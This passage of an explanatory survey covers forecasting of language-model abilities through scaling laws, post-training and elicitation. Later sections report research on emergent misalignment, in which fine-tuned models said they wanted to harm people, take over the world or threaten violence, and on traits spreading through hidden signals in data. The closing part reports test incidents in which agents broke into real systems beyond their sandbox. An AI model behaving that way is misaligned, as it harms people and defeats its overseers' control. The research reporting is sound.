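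−(average of log pass rate) = a/C^k

Here a and k are positive constants. Averaging logarithms gives hard problems a lot of weight. If a model solves one problem in 50% of its attempts and another in 2%, the ordinary average is 26%, but averaging the logarithms gives the equivalent of 10%. Zero has no logarithm, so OpenAI could use only problems that every small model had solved at least once.

It therefore left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the other 149 into six groups by difficulty. It recorded its predictions before GPT-4 had finished training, using models with at most a thousandth of the compute. The published chart shows the third-easiest group, for which the forecast was very accurate. The forecasts for most of the other groups were almost as accurate, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest one. Results on individual problems were less regular than results for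 the groups, and larger models occasionally did worse than smaller ones.

This is good evidence because OpenAI recorded the predictions in advance. But the 15 omitted problems matter most to anyone worried about new abilities, since small models could not reliably solve them. OpenAI also published no such forecast for the professional exams that drew attention to GPT-4.

A trend across smaller models can mislead because it may reverse in a larger one. In the Hindsight Neglect test, a model must judge whether someone was right to take a bet, given the odds, when the result went against those odds. Scores had fallen as models grew, but GPT-4 reversed the decline, an example of U-shaped scaling.

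### Meta's forecast for Llama 3

Meta used the two-step method for its largest Llama 3 model, which has 405 billion parameters and took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a forecast for ARC Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions:

1. Meta trained models of 40 million to 16 billion parameters with between 6 × 10^18 and 10^22 FLOP. For the best model at each budget, it measured the loss on the correct answers and fitted a straight line against compute on a logarithmic scale.
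2. It fitted an S-shaped curve from that loss to accuracy, using these models and the older Llama 2 family.

The forecast only slightly underestimated the final score. The paper describes the extrapolation as covering more than four orders of magnitude, but the final model used about 3,800 times the compute of the largest test run, which is closer to three and a half.

The second step also used data from much larger models. The biggest Llama 2 model has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 2 trillion tokens, which took about 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP. The new model used only about 45 times as much compute. A developer without a previous generation of large models would have had to extend the curve much further. Llama 2 also used different training data and a different way of dividing text into tokens, so the good result depended partly on the two families behaving alike.

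Meta also used small runs to choose its training data. It trained several small models on each candidate mixture, used them to predict how a large model would do, then trained a larger model on the most promising mixture to test it. The final mixture was about half general knowledge, a quarter mathematics and reasoning, 17% code and 8% text in languages other than English.

A change that improves a small model may not improve a large one. Near the end of pretraining, Meta added practice problems from two mathematics benchmarks. An 8-billion-parameter model's scores rose by 24.0% on one benchmark and 6.4% on the other, but the 405-billion-parameter model's improvement was negligible.

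### Why the probability of the wrong options matters

*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) identifies a reason the second step is weaker than the first. On a multiple-choice question, the loss depends only on the probability the model gives the correct option, but whether the model answers correctly also depends on how it divides the remaining probability.

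Suppose a model gives the correct option on a four-option question a probability of 40%. It answers correctly if it gives the other three options 20% each, but incorrectly if it gives one of them 60%. Its loss on the correct option is the same in both cases.

The result can therefore change back and forth while the loss falls. Here is an invented example with three models of increasing size:

| | Smallest | Middle | Largest |
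|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct option | 2% | 10% | 30% |
| Loss on the correct option | 3.91 | 2.30 | 1.20 |
| Probability of the strongest wrong option | 1% | 15% | 20% |
| Answer | Correct | Wrong | Correct |

Correct and wrong options can both gain probability as models grow, because the smallest model gives most of its probability to words that are not among the options. Larger models learn that the answer should be one of the options.

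Schaeffer and colleagues tested five families of models on twelve benchmarks and calculated, for each question, how closely the models' scores followed their training compute. On ARC Challenge, when the score was the log probability of the correct option, the correlation was above 0.75 for about 90% of questions. When they divided the probability of the correct option by the total for all the options, the correlation was above 0.75 for only about 40% of questions. Scoring each answer as simply right or wrong weakened the correlation further. The Brier score, though continuous, did not restore it, because it too depends on the probabilities of the wrong options.

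Averaging over many questions doesn't necessarily remove the problem. If a larger model moves probability from one wrong option to another, its score changes only if one of those options was close to overtaking the correct answer, so there is no reason to expect the changes to cancel out. A possible remedy is to fit a separate scaling law for each wrong option on each question. The probabilities of correct and wrong options tended to rise together, but for a given probability of the correct option, the probability of the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude. The researchers left open whether anyone could extrapolate such laws accurately.

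Meta's second step does not model the probabilities of the wrong options. It can still work if the large model divides probability among them in roughly the same way as the smaller models did, which seems to have happened on ARC Challenge. OpenAI's coding forecast avoided this problem because HumanEval is not multiple-choice.

### How many tasks follow a regular curve

Successful forecasts for a few tasks say little about how often the method works. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study by Gadre and others, who had trained models on several collections of text. They looked for tasks on which the score followed a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss, and found 18, or 39%. They sorted the other 28 into five types:

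- inverse: the score falls as the loss improves;
- nonmonotonic: the score changes direction, for example rising and then falling;
- noisy: the score improves, but with so much scatter that a fitted curve is of little use;
- trendless: the score has no visible relationship with the loss;
- breakthrough: the score stays low and then rises steeply.

Even a regular trend may depend on which text researchers use to measure loss. Gadre and others had trained some models on C4, a collection of web pages, and others on a broader collection called RedPajama. Lourie and colleagues compared these models on the same test questions, using loss on C4 and loss on computer code. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible ending to a passage, both sets of models followed the same curve when loss was measured on C4, but the models trained on C4 seemed much better when it was measured on code. On CoQA,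 a test of answering questions in conversation, the models trained on RedPajama seemed better when loss was measured on C4, and those trained on C4 seemed better when it was measured on code.

The set-up of an experiment also affects how scores change with scale. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* compares two studies that share ten tasks and shows three on which their curves differ. On CommonsenseQA, scores changed direction in one study and improved steadily in the other. The studies used different model designs and numbers of answer choices.

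Such differences also suggest that the 39% figure is not a fixed property of language models. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, one study found no trend because its models covered too narrow a range of losses, while the other covered a wider range and found one. Some of the 28 irregular tasks might also show regular trends if more models were tested. Lourie and colleagues note that the two studies may share undetected biases. They also limit their conclusion to current practice, since better methods of measuring and fitting may overcome these difficulties. Gadre and others had found that average scores over dozens of tasks follow clearer trends than scores on single tasks.

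Badly tuned small models are one source of error that developers can fix. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, trained models with as few as 4 million parameters and varied the training settings, such as how fast the parameters change. When they tried only 4 combinations of settings at each size, no scaling law for the loss was visible. It appeared with 64 combinations and became accurate with 256. Larger models were less sensitive to the settings. The share of settings that came close to the best loss rose from 7.9% at 4 million parameters to 28.1% at 134 million. A careless comparison of small models may therefore reflect differences in how well they were tuned. Even with thorough tuning, small errors grew when the researchers extrapolated the loss, and those errors carry over into forecasts of task scores based on it.

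### Moving the threshold to smaller models

If small models all score no better than chance on a task, researchers can make the task easier for them. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned small models on different amounts of data for a task. Fine-tuned models began to beat chance at a higher loss than models that only received a prompt, and more data raised that loss further. The researchers fitted a curve to this shift and extended it back to no fine-tuning to estimate the loss at which a prompted model would begin to succeed.

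They tested the method on four benchmarks, including MMLU and a set of school mathematics problems, where larger models had already passed the threshold. In some cases, it correctly predicted whether models trained with up to four times as much compute would pass. This range is short. The method also needs training examples for the task, so it can't predict abilities that nobody has thought of yet, which include many of those that developers would most like to be warned about.

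### Laws fitted across published models

Few researchers can afford to train a series of models, but hundreds of finished ones are public. They are hard to combine in one scaling law because some families get much better results than others from the same compute. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, deal with this by putting a measure of general capability between compute and the task:

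capability = (efficiency of the family) × log(compute) + constant

A second formula, an S-shaped curve, predicts the score on a new task from capability. Each model family has its own efficiency and constant, but all families share this curve.

To measure capability, the researchers collected the scores of 77 models from 21 families on standard tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. Models that did well on one test usually did well on the others, so a single number for each model captured nearly 80% of the variation between models, and three numbers captured about 97%. The first number was roughly an average of all the tests, the second emphasised reasoning and the third programming. Within each family, the first number rose almost in a straight line with the logarithm of compute.

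With so many models, the researchers could fill in the gaps between the few sizes that one developer trains. Several abilities that others had called emergent followed a smooth S-shaped curve, which the researchers could predict from models weaker than the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. The same method predicted how much models would gain from writing out their reasoning. It also predicted, from models weaker than GPT-3.5, how well GPT-4 would perform on agent tests, in which a model carries out a task over many steps.

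The prediction for GPT-4 used GPT-4's own scores on the standard tests, so it could be made only after the model existed. Much of a model's performance on complicated tests can be predicted from its performance on simple ones, which saves expensive testing. Before a model is trained, the developer must first predict its capability from compute, and that works only if the new model uses compute as efficiently as its predecessors. Ruan and colleagues tested their laws on existing models they had left out when fitting them, and published the laws in advance so that others could check them against future models.

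### Fitting accuracy directly to compute

A two-step forecast can go wrong at either step, and Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, argue that the errors compound. Their team at Apple fitted accuracy, Q, to training compute with one formula:

−log Q = A/C^α

A and α are constants for each benchmark, as long as the number of training tokens per parameter stays the same. For multiple-choice tests, they first rescale the accuracy so that guessing counts as 0 and a perfect score as 1. On a test with four options, 40% correct becomes (40 − 25)/(100 − 25), or 0.2.

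The formula produces an S-shaped curve. If α is 0.3 and a model scores 20%, models with ten, a hundred and a thousand times its compute score 45%, 67% and 82%, while those with a tenth and a hundredth score 4% and 0.2%. The curve is of the same kind as the one for answers that count only if every token is right, but it uses compute instead of the number of parameters. A benchmark score that rises steeply can therefore still be forecast, provided that the small models score measurably above zero.

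The researchers ran 130 experiments, with models of up to 17 billion parameters and up to 350 billion training tokens. They fitted the formula on runs of 3 × 10^18 to 6 × 10^21 FLOP and predicted the results of runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute as the largest of these. The average error across twelve benchmarks was 2.0 percentage points. It was 0.5 points on SciQ, a set of science questions, and 5.6 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

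These results are good, but they cover a modest range. The fit excluded every run that scored less than five points above guessing, because such results are too noisy. It therefore can't be used to predict when a task that all small models still fail will become possible. The formula also assumes that enough compute will bring any score to 100%, though the researchers offer a variant with a lower ceiling for benchmarks that contain wrong or ambiguous answers.

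### More informative signals than the average loss

Two methods from 2026 keep some of the detail that is lost when a model's loss is averaged. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) gave models an expert's written solution and recorded how well they predicted each token. A model that can't yet solve a problem may still predict a crucial step well when given the steps before it. The researchers computed ten statistics, such as whether the expert's token was the model's top prediction, and averaged each in eight ways, for example by giving rare tokens more weight.

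They tried this on 18 reasoning models, with 0.6 billion to 70 billion parameters, and six difficult benchmarks. Their method used four of the benchmarks to learn which of the 80 resulting measures mattered, then ranked the models on the other two. Its rankings had an average correlation of 0.81 with the real ones, compared with 0.36 for loss on ordinary web text. When they followed single models through training, the same kind of measure predicted accuracy over an 18-fold increase in compute, with about half the error of existing methods. The method requires worked solutions, which in these experiments came from stronger language models, so it can't be used for a task that no person or model can do yet.

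Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, drop the fixed formula. They trained a small neural network on records of 144 public training runs, each with scores on 66 tasks. The network predicts the scores for the rest of a new run given its first 20%, using the scores so far and the model's probabilities on 256,000 separate tokens. Its average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for S-shaped curves fitted to average loss. The curves had an advantage, because the researchers gave them the true future loss.

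The network also gives an uncertainty range for each prediction, and its 80% ranges contained the true result 77.6% of the time. It was trained on data from models of at most a billion parameters but still worked on some of up to 12 billion. Its errors varied by task, from 0.5 points on HellaSwag to 5.3 on BoolQ. A developer can use such a forecast to decide whether to continue a run, but not whether to start one, because the forecast requires a fifth of the run to be complete, which is already expensive for a very large model.

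The long-range successes each concern one benchmark that a developer chose to publish, while the tests on many benchmarks cover much shorter ranges:

| Source | What it predicted | Largest increase in compute | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *GPT-4 Technical Report* | Pass rates on 149 coding problems | At least 1,000-fold | Accurate, except on the easiest group |
| *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* | Accuracy on ARC Challenge | About 3,800-fold, with help from Llama 2 | Slight underestimate |
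| Snell and colleagues | Whether models would pass a threshold, four benchmarks | 4-fold | Correct in some cases |
| Krajewski and colleagues | Accuracy on twelve benchmarks | 6.7-fold | Average error of 2.0 points |
| Patel and colleagues | Accuracy later in a training run | 18-fold | About half the error of other methods |
| Hu and colleagues | Accuracy later in a training run, 66 tasks | 5-fold | Average error of 2.0 points |

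### Forecasting when a circuit will form

Howe (2026) makes a bolder claim in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, predicting when in training a model will acquire an ability by watching for a part of the network that forms earlier. The ability is copying repeated sequences with induction heads, and the earlier part is the previous-token head they depend on.

Howe trained 30 two-layer Transformers on an artificial language, changing only the random seed. The models learned to copy after 5,650 to 7,400 training steps. In every run, the earlier attention head formed first, typically 975 steps before the model learned to copy. The order in which the runs developed this head almost perfectly matched the order in which they learned to copy. Training loss showed the same order, but only about 50 steps in advance. Howe then settled on a prediction rule and tested it unchanged on 20 new runs with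 a different network width or a different artificial language. In 19 of them, the model learned to copy within the predicted 300-step range.

The test was careful, and Howe also published the predictions that failed. But all 30 original runs finished learning within a fairly narrow period, so always guessing 6,525 steps would never have been wrong by more than 875. The fixed delay also failed when Howe changed the learning rate, and Howe had to replace it with a rule based on a proportion of the training time. In another artificial language, the earlier head was useful in its own right and gave a false alarm in all ten runs that could not learn to copy. Combining two signals avoided those false alarms.

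Howe limits the claim to small models and to abilities whose precursors researchers already know. For most abilities of large models, nobody knows which circuit to watch. The method predicts when an ability will appear in a training run already under way, but a developer deciding how large a model to build needs to know whether it will appear at all.

### What post-training adds

Most of these laws describe models straight after pretraining, but people use models that have also been post-trained. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) therefore estimated the score a developer can reach after post-training for a given amount of pretraining compute. They used about 5,000 existing test results and evaluated more than 2,000 further models. For each of six benchmarks, they fitted an S-shaped curve above all but the top 2%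 of models, which they treated as possible outliers. For 10^24 FLOP, the curves give 83% on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, and 54% on the hardest problems in a mathematics benchmark.

The researchers grouped the models by release date and checked each period's curve against the next period's models. On four benchmarks, the share of newer models below the curve stayed within two percentage points of 98%. In mathematics, newer models kept scoring above the curve, so the best score for the same pretraining compute kept rising. These checks covered only amounts of compute that the older models had already used, so they show how long such a curve stays valid, not how well it predicts the scores of larger models.

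Zhang and colleagues also compared the curves with models' scores before post-training. The models were already close to the curve on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU that depends heavily on knowledge, but far below it on mathematics and following instructions. A forecast based only on pretraining will therefore be least informative about the skills that post-training improves most.

Reinforcement learning has begun to get scaling laws of its own. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 hours of processor time on experiments and fitted the success rate, R, to the compute spent on reinforcement learning, C:

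R = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (M/C)^B)

R₀ is the starting success rate, A is the ceiling, M is the compute at which the model is halfway between R₀ and A, and B sets how steeply the success rate rises. If R₀ is 20%, A is 60% and B is 1, the model reaches 40% at M. Ten times as much compute raises that to 56%, and another tenfold increase adds only about three points.

Some training recipes changed the ceiling, while others mostly changed how quickly the model approached it. A recipe that does better in a short test can therefore do worse in a long one, but fitting the curve may reveal this early. For an 8-billion-parameter model, the researchers fitted the curve to the first 50,000 processor-hours and correctly predicted the run's progress up to 100,000, only twice as far. The test problems also came from the same collection as the training problems, so the law doesn't show how far the improvement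 carries over to other kinds of work.

### Compute spent on answering

A model can also do better if it uses more compute on each question. The simplest way is to try repeatedly. If a model solves a programming problem in 1% of attempts, the chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts works is 63%. Researchers call this chance pass@k, where k is the number of attempts.

Krajewski and colleagues extended their formula to predict pass@k from both training compute and the number of attempts. They included a term for the interaction between the two because models trained with more compute gained more from extra attempts. After fitting the formula on HumanEval with up to 32 attempts and 6 × 10^21 FLOP, they predicted results beyond those limits with an average error of 2.8 percentage points.

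*Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) fits a similar formula for each number of attempts, k, with an added constant for errors that no amount of compute would remove. The fitted constants change greatly with k, so a developer can choose k to make a forecast more reliable. More attempts can help by turning very low success rates into scores that a test can measure.

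Pass@k counts a problem as solved if any attempt succeeds, which is useful for programs because a computer can run them and discard the failures. For a medical question or a legal argument, someone still has to recognise the right answer among a hundred. Reasoning models usually use their extra compute to produce one long chain of reasoning instead, in which later steps build on earlier ones. Neither formula includes the length of that chain, so a developer who doubles it has to measure the effect separately.

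## Behaviours discovered only after training

Developers can forecast a model's scores only on tests that exist. A foundation model accepts any text a person types, so the tests cover a small part of what it can do. Its other abilities can surprise its developers even if every measured score improves exactly as forecast.

Larger tests help only up to a point. Suppose a model responds harmfully to one request in 10,000. A test of 1,000 requests has a 90% chance of missing this, while a product that handles a million requests a day will give about 100 harmful responses daily. A larger test would catch the problem if it included the right kind of request, but testers can't sample kinds of request they haven't thought of.

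### Abilities that nobody has tried

Ganguli and colleagues give the example of AI Dungeon, a video game whose developers had fine-tuned GPT-3 for fantasy role-playing. Players found inputs that made the model discuss any topic, which gave them access to GPT-3's full range of abilities.

To show that a harmful ability can go unnoticed in the same way, the researchers chose a task for which people did not normally use language models, predicting whether a defendant will commit another crime. They oppose using language models for this, and picked it because the harm is so obvious. Their data covered more than 7,000 defendants arrested in Broward County, Florida, with risk scores from a proprietary program called COMPAS. The news organisation ProPublica had found those scores inaccurate and racially biased. The experiment had three steps:

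1. A prompt described a defendant's sex, age, current charge and criminal record, and asked whether this person would commit another crime within two years. A second version of the prompt added the defendant's race.
2. The prompt also included 50 other defendants with the correct answers, less than 1% of the data.
3. The researchers compared the probabilities that the model gave to "Yes" and "No" with what the defendant had actually done.

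Accuracy rose with model size, reaching 63% for the largest model (52 billion parameters), compared with 66% for COMPAS. Adding race to the prompt made no significant difference to accuracy, but it changed how the errors were distributed between Black and white defendants. The researchers divided the rate at which each system wrongly predicted that Black defendants would reoffend by the same rate for white defendants. A fair system would score 1 on this measure. COMPAS scored 1.92, and the largest model scored 1.5 without race and 2.21 with it.

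With race in the prompt, the model wrongly predicted another crime for 30% of Black defendants and 12.6% of white ones, lower than COMPAS's rates of 45% and 24%. The ratio between the model's two rates is about 2.4, so one of the published figures is probably slightly off. The model was also less accurate than COMPAS, so it presumably missed more of the people who did reoffend.

Ganguli and colleagues attach large caveats to these results. There are many measures of fairness, and no system can satisfy all of them at once. The models showed no clear trend with size on another measure, the ratio of accuracy for Black and white defendants. Records of this kind also contain errors and biases, and comparisons with a proprietary program are never precise. These limits make the experiment poor evidence of how a language model would perform in court, though it is still good evidence that the models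 had a questionable ability nobody had looked for.

Scale was partly the cause, because accuracy rose with model size and the racial disparity began to grow at around 12 billion parameters. But both changed gradually, and the ability stayed unknown because nobody had tested for it.

The same paper includes a harmless example. The researchers gave models a viewer's age, gender, occupation and past film ratings, but no solved examples from other viewers, and asked for the viewer's rating of another film on a five-point scale. The typical error fell smoothly from 1.06 points for the smallest model to 0.94 for the largest. Predicting each film's average rating gives an error of 0.98, and the best specialised system had reached 0.82. Extending the curve suggested that a language model would need 800 trillion parameters to match that system. Once someone had thought of the task, it was easy to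 plot a trend and see that the method would take too much computing to be worthwhile.

### Varied answers to a single request

A model's outputs are also open-ended. When Ganguli and colleagues asked an assistant with 52 billion parameters to say something offensive, it instead listed offences by other AI systems and got some of the details wrong. When they asked whether it was sure, it gave misleading answers. Testing a request once is therefore a poor guide to how the model will respond to the same request again, or later in the conversation.

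The researchers also gave models of several sizes 1,000 openings from web text, half of them toxic, and collected 25 continuations of each. An automatic detector rated the continuations as more toxic as model size increased. Scale is the most likely cause here, because the prompts were the same at every size. However, the detector is imperfect, and the researchers don't know how noticeable the increase would be to a reader.

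### Whether the list of possible abilities has an end

Nolfi (2023), in *On the Unexpected Abilities of Large Language Models*, explains that a language model trained to predict words acquires other abilities because accurate prediction indirectly requires them. Suppose a story mentions a chest containing only a key, and then someone takes the key. The next sentence may have the person unlock a door, but it can't have them take an apple out of the chest. To predict this well, a model has to keep track of what is in the chest. It similarly has to keep track of what a character knows to predict what that character will say.

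Nolfi thinks it is easier to set limits on the full range of abilities that language models could ever have than to predict which ones a model of a given size will have. Human language developed to suit human minds, so the abilities needed to understand it should be ones that humans have. A model trained only to predict human text should therefore not develop abilities unknown to people, though it might still outperform them or behave badly.

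This doesn't help a tester much, because the list of human abilities is very long. The argument also excludes learning by trial and error. Nolfi's example is AlphaZero, a DeepMind system that learned Go by playing against itself and so wasn't limited to strategies people already knew. Developers now do much more than pretraining, including a lot of reinforcement learning, so the bound probably applies less well to current models than to those of 2023.

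### Getting more out of the same model

Elicitation means getting a model to show an ability it already has. The best-known technique is chain-of-thought prompting, published in 2022. Suppose a school buys seven boxes of 12 pens, gives away 15 and divides the rest among three classes. A model that answers immediately has to produce 23 without writing any intermediate results. With chain-of-thought prompting, it first writes that there are 84 pens and then that 69 remain, and it can use each result to work out the next.

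The technique changes none of the model's parameters, and it worked on existing kinds of model. Tests that required an immediate answer had therefore understated what those models could do. The technique helped only the larger LaMDA models, so in that family the ability also depended on scale.

Post-training is harder to interpret because it can reveal an old ability or teach a new one. The best recent evidence comes from Zhang and colleagues, who estimated ceilings for scores after post-training. Many of the models in their data share a base model, so differences between models with the same base come from what developers did afterwards. For models pretrained with 10^24 FLOP, the estimated ceiling on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, is 42%, about half the ceiling for following instructions.

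Base models trained with more compute sometimes scored lower than those trained with less, but the highest scores reached after post-training rose much more consistently with compute. A base model's score therefore seems to depend partly on how readily its abilities appear in tests, which compute does not determine.

The ceiling in mathematics kept rising for a fixed amount of compute, so larger training runs can't explain the rise. It must have come from better training data, better post-training or both, unless the models had trained on the test questions. Zhang and colleagues checked the most advanced models for this on a 2025 mathematics competition and found no clear evidence that it had inflated their scores.

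Tools can also extend a model's abilities without any training. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes an AI agent as a language model plus a "harness", the program that writes its prompts, runs the tools it calls and returns the results. With a harness, a model that could otherwise only describe a program may be able to run it and use the error message to correct it. Developers can also give the agent more time. In the tests of cyber abilities described next, models made further progress with every increase in the number of tokens they could use, up to a limit of 100 million per attempt. Testing them with a tenth of that limit would have underestimated their abilities.

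### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose language model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting security flaws in software. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) write that Anthropic "did not explicitly train" the model to have these abilities, and attribute them to general improvements in writing code, reasoning and working autonomously.

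Mythos Preview was far better at exploiting software flaws than the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6. A month earlier, Anthropic had written that Opus 4.6 was much better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. In one test on flaws that developers had already fixed, Opus 4.6 produced a working attack twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times when Anthropic repeated the test. Some Anthropic engineers with no security training asked Mythos Preview to find a serious flaw overnight and had a working attack the next morning.

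Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic. Over 99% of the flaws the model had found were still unrepaired, so the company could not publish details for others to check. But it paid outside experts to review 198 of the model's reports, and they agreed exactly with the model's assessment of severity in 89% of them.

The ability was "not explicitly trained" only in the sense that it was a side effect of skills Anthropic did want. The company had been trying to make its models better at writing and repairing code, and Carlini and colleagues say that the improvements that help a model fix flaws also help it exploit them. Their explanation doesn't separate the effect of a larger training run from that of better post-training, so it doesn't show whether scale was the main cause.

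The harness and the number of attempts also contributed. Anthropic ran many copies of the model at once, each on a different part of a program. It spent under $20,000 on about a thousand runs that examined one operating system. The run that found the most serious flaw there cost less than $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run it would be. Someone who tried the model only once would probably have concluded that it couldn't find such flaws.

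Tests for cyber abilities already existed, so a lack of them does not explain why Claude Mythos Preview's abilities were discovered only after training. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reports in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that it had tracked such abilities since 2023, when models struggled with beginners' exercises. No model could complete its expert-level exercises before April 2025, and Mythos Preview completed 73% of them.

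The institute also tests models on a simulated attack on a company's network. The attack has 32 steps, which the institute estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. With so few attempts, the true success rate could be from about 7% to 65%. On average, Mythos Preview completed 22 steps, while Opus 4.6, the next best model, completed 16.

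These results show the effect of scoring that Schaeffer and colleagues described. Models went from never completing an attack to succeeding in almost a third of attempts, while the highest average number of steps completed rose by six. Tracking the steps would have given some warning, but the steps are not equally difficult, and the average alone could not have predicted when a model would complete an attack.

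The simulation is easier than a real attack on a well-run company because it has no defenders and no penalty for triggering an alarm. Mythos Preview failed to finish a second simulation, of an industrial control system, because it got stuck in the ordinary office network. The AI Security Institute concludes that the model could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access to the network, but can't say whether it could attack well-defended ones.

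### Broad misbehaviour after narrow fine-tuning

Some discoveries concern a model's conduct rather than its skills. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and other models on answers containing code with security flaws. The models then misbehaved on questions unrelated to code, for example by saying they wanted to harm people or take over the world. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), fine-tuning had no such effect when the code was secure, or when the insecure code appeared in an educational setting. The effect therefore seems to depend on what the flawed code implies about the assistant that supplied it.

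Researchers call this "emergent misalignment". Here "emergent" means that the behaviour was absent from the training data and came as a surprise. It doesn't imply that the behaviour appears at a particular model size.

The rate of misaligned answers depends heavily on the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that Betley and colleagues reported a rate of 20% on eight questions chosen for their interesting results, but only 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. Schreiber and Goldstein therefore wrote 240 unfinished sentences that didn't hint at any particular ending, such as one about what the speaker would do after a betrayal. One model had the speaker end the friendship when it was fine-tuned on secure code, but threaten the person with a gun when it was fine-tuned on insecure code.

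Later experiments used other kinds of training data. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) tested models fine-tuned on narrow medical, financial or sports data, while *Position* (2026), a sceptical paper, used data that expressed harmless preferences.

| Fine-tuning data | Source | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code, 8 selected questions | Betley and colleagues | 20% |
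| Insecure code, 48 questions fixed in advance | Betley and colleagues | 6% |
| Medical | *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* | 26.8% |
| Financial | *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* | 34.5% |
| Sports | *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* | 27.3% |
| Aesthetic preferences | *Position* | 5.9% |
| Preferences for scatological content | *Position* | 4.5% |

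These studies used different questions and different rules for what counts as misaligned, so small differences between their results mean little. The last two rows matter most for interpreting low rates. If harmless data can make around 5% of a model's answers look misaligned, a similar rate after training on insecure code may have little to do with the insecurity. To account for this, Schreiber and Goldstein subtract the result for a copy of the model trained on secure code.

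### How far size explains it

With that correction, Schreiber and Goldstein found the effect again in GPT-4o. Its misalignment rose by 13.4 percentage points on their unfinished sentences and by 23.1 points on a test of deception. Among 12 open models with 4 billion to 671 billion parameters, only DeepSeek-V3.1, with 671 billion, and Qwen3, with 235 billion, showed the effect with both random seeds they tried. Across all 13 models, the correlation between size and the strength of the effect was 0.67.

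That makes size a plausible influence, but 200 billion parameters is not a reliable threshold. The correlation depends largely on a few very large models, and GPT-4o's size is only an outside estimate. The version of DeepSeek-V3.1 without post-training has as many parameters but showed the effect with only one seed. The original experiments also found the effect in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model specialised for code. Using medical data, other researchers measured a rate of about 42% in a general Qwen3 model of that size and between 0% and 9% in one with 8 billion parameters. The size at which the effect appears therefore seems to vary with the data.

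Misalignment also depends on how long a model is trained. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of each model during fine-tuning and looked for the last one that was not significantly more misaligned than its counterpart trained on secure code. On average, that copy had learned 93% of the task. DeepSeek-V3.1 reached this point after only 8 of 40 steps. They conclude that the misbehaviour comes from training for too long, and that developers can mostly avoid it by stopping early.

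This is useful advice, but a difference too small to be statistically significant isn't necessarily zero. When the researchers used prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour, the copy of Qwen3 that had stopped training early behaved much like the fully trained one. Stopping early may sometimes hide the problem from ordinary tests without removing it.

### What changes inside the model

Fine-tuning is clearly the immediate cause, since the same model behaves well without it, but researchers disagree about what the fine-tuning does. A popular explanation is that a language model can imitate many characters because its pretraining text contains many kinds of speaker. Fine-tuning on bad answers may bring out a character who gives bad answers in general. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) argues for this view, citing research that found patterns linked to character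 traits early in pretraining and showed that the same patterns still influenced the finished model.

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) looked for a change of character in the patterns of activity inside several models. In all of them, patterns linked to sarcasm, manipulation, role-play and requests to bypass restrictions became stronger, while those linked to refusal, empathy and the model's identity as an assistant became weaker. These results fit a change of character, although most of the 200 patterns that shifted furthest in each direction had no obvious connection with good or bad behaviour.

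If every harmful dataset brought out the same character, each should change the model's internal activity in a similar way. Soligo and colleagues averaged the difference between the internal activity of a misaligned model and that of the original, and found that the averages for several datasets pointed in nearly the same direction. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) reports an exception. Removing the direction found in a model trained on insecure code from one trained on bad medical advice made the medical model more misaligned, although removing the medical model's own direction reduced its misbehaviour. Insecure code and bad medical advice may therefore lead to similar behaviour through different internal changes.

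*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) suggests that fine-tuning also damages the model's ability to keep characters apart. When models fine-tuned on harmful data filled in questionnaires in character, their answers were more extreme and varied more when the same character was asked the same question again. The two explanations are compatible, since a model could both favour a bad character and play all its characters less distinctly.

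Misalignment can also spread through data that looks harmless. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code and had it generate sequences of numbers. They discarded every sequence containing a number with bad associations, such as 666, and trained another model on the rest. That model could still become misaligned. Inspecting the numbers would not have revealed the problem, so a developer could discover it only by testing the trained model. The misalignment came from the training method, not from the model's scale.

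### Incidents during testing in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their cyber abilities. Anthropic also reported that Claude models had reached real systems during security exercises that year. The models were supposed to find a hidden "flag" on a practice network, but a set-up error had left them with internet access.

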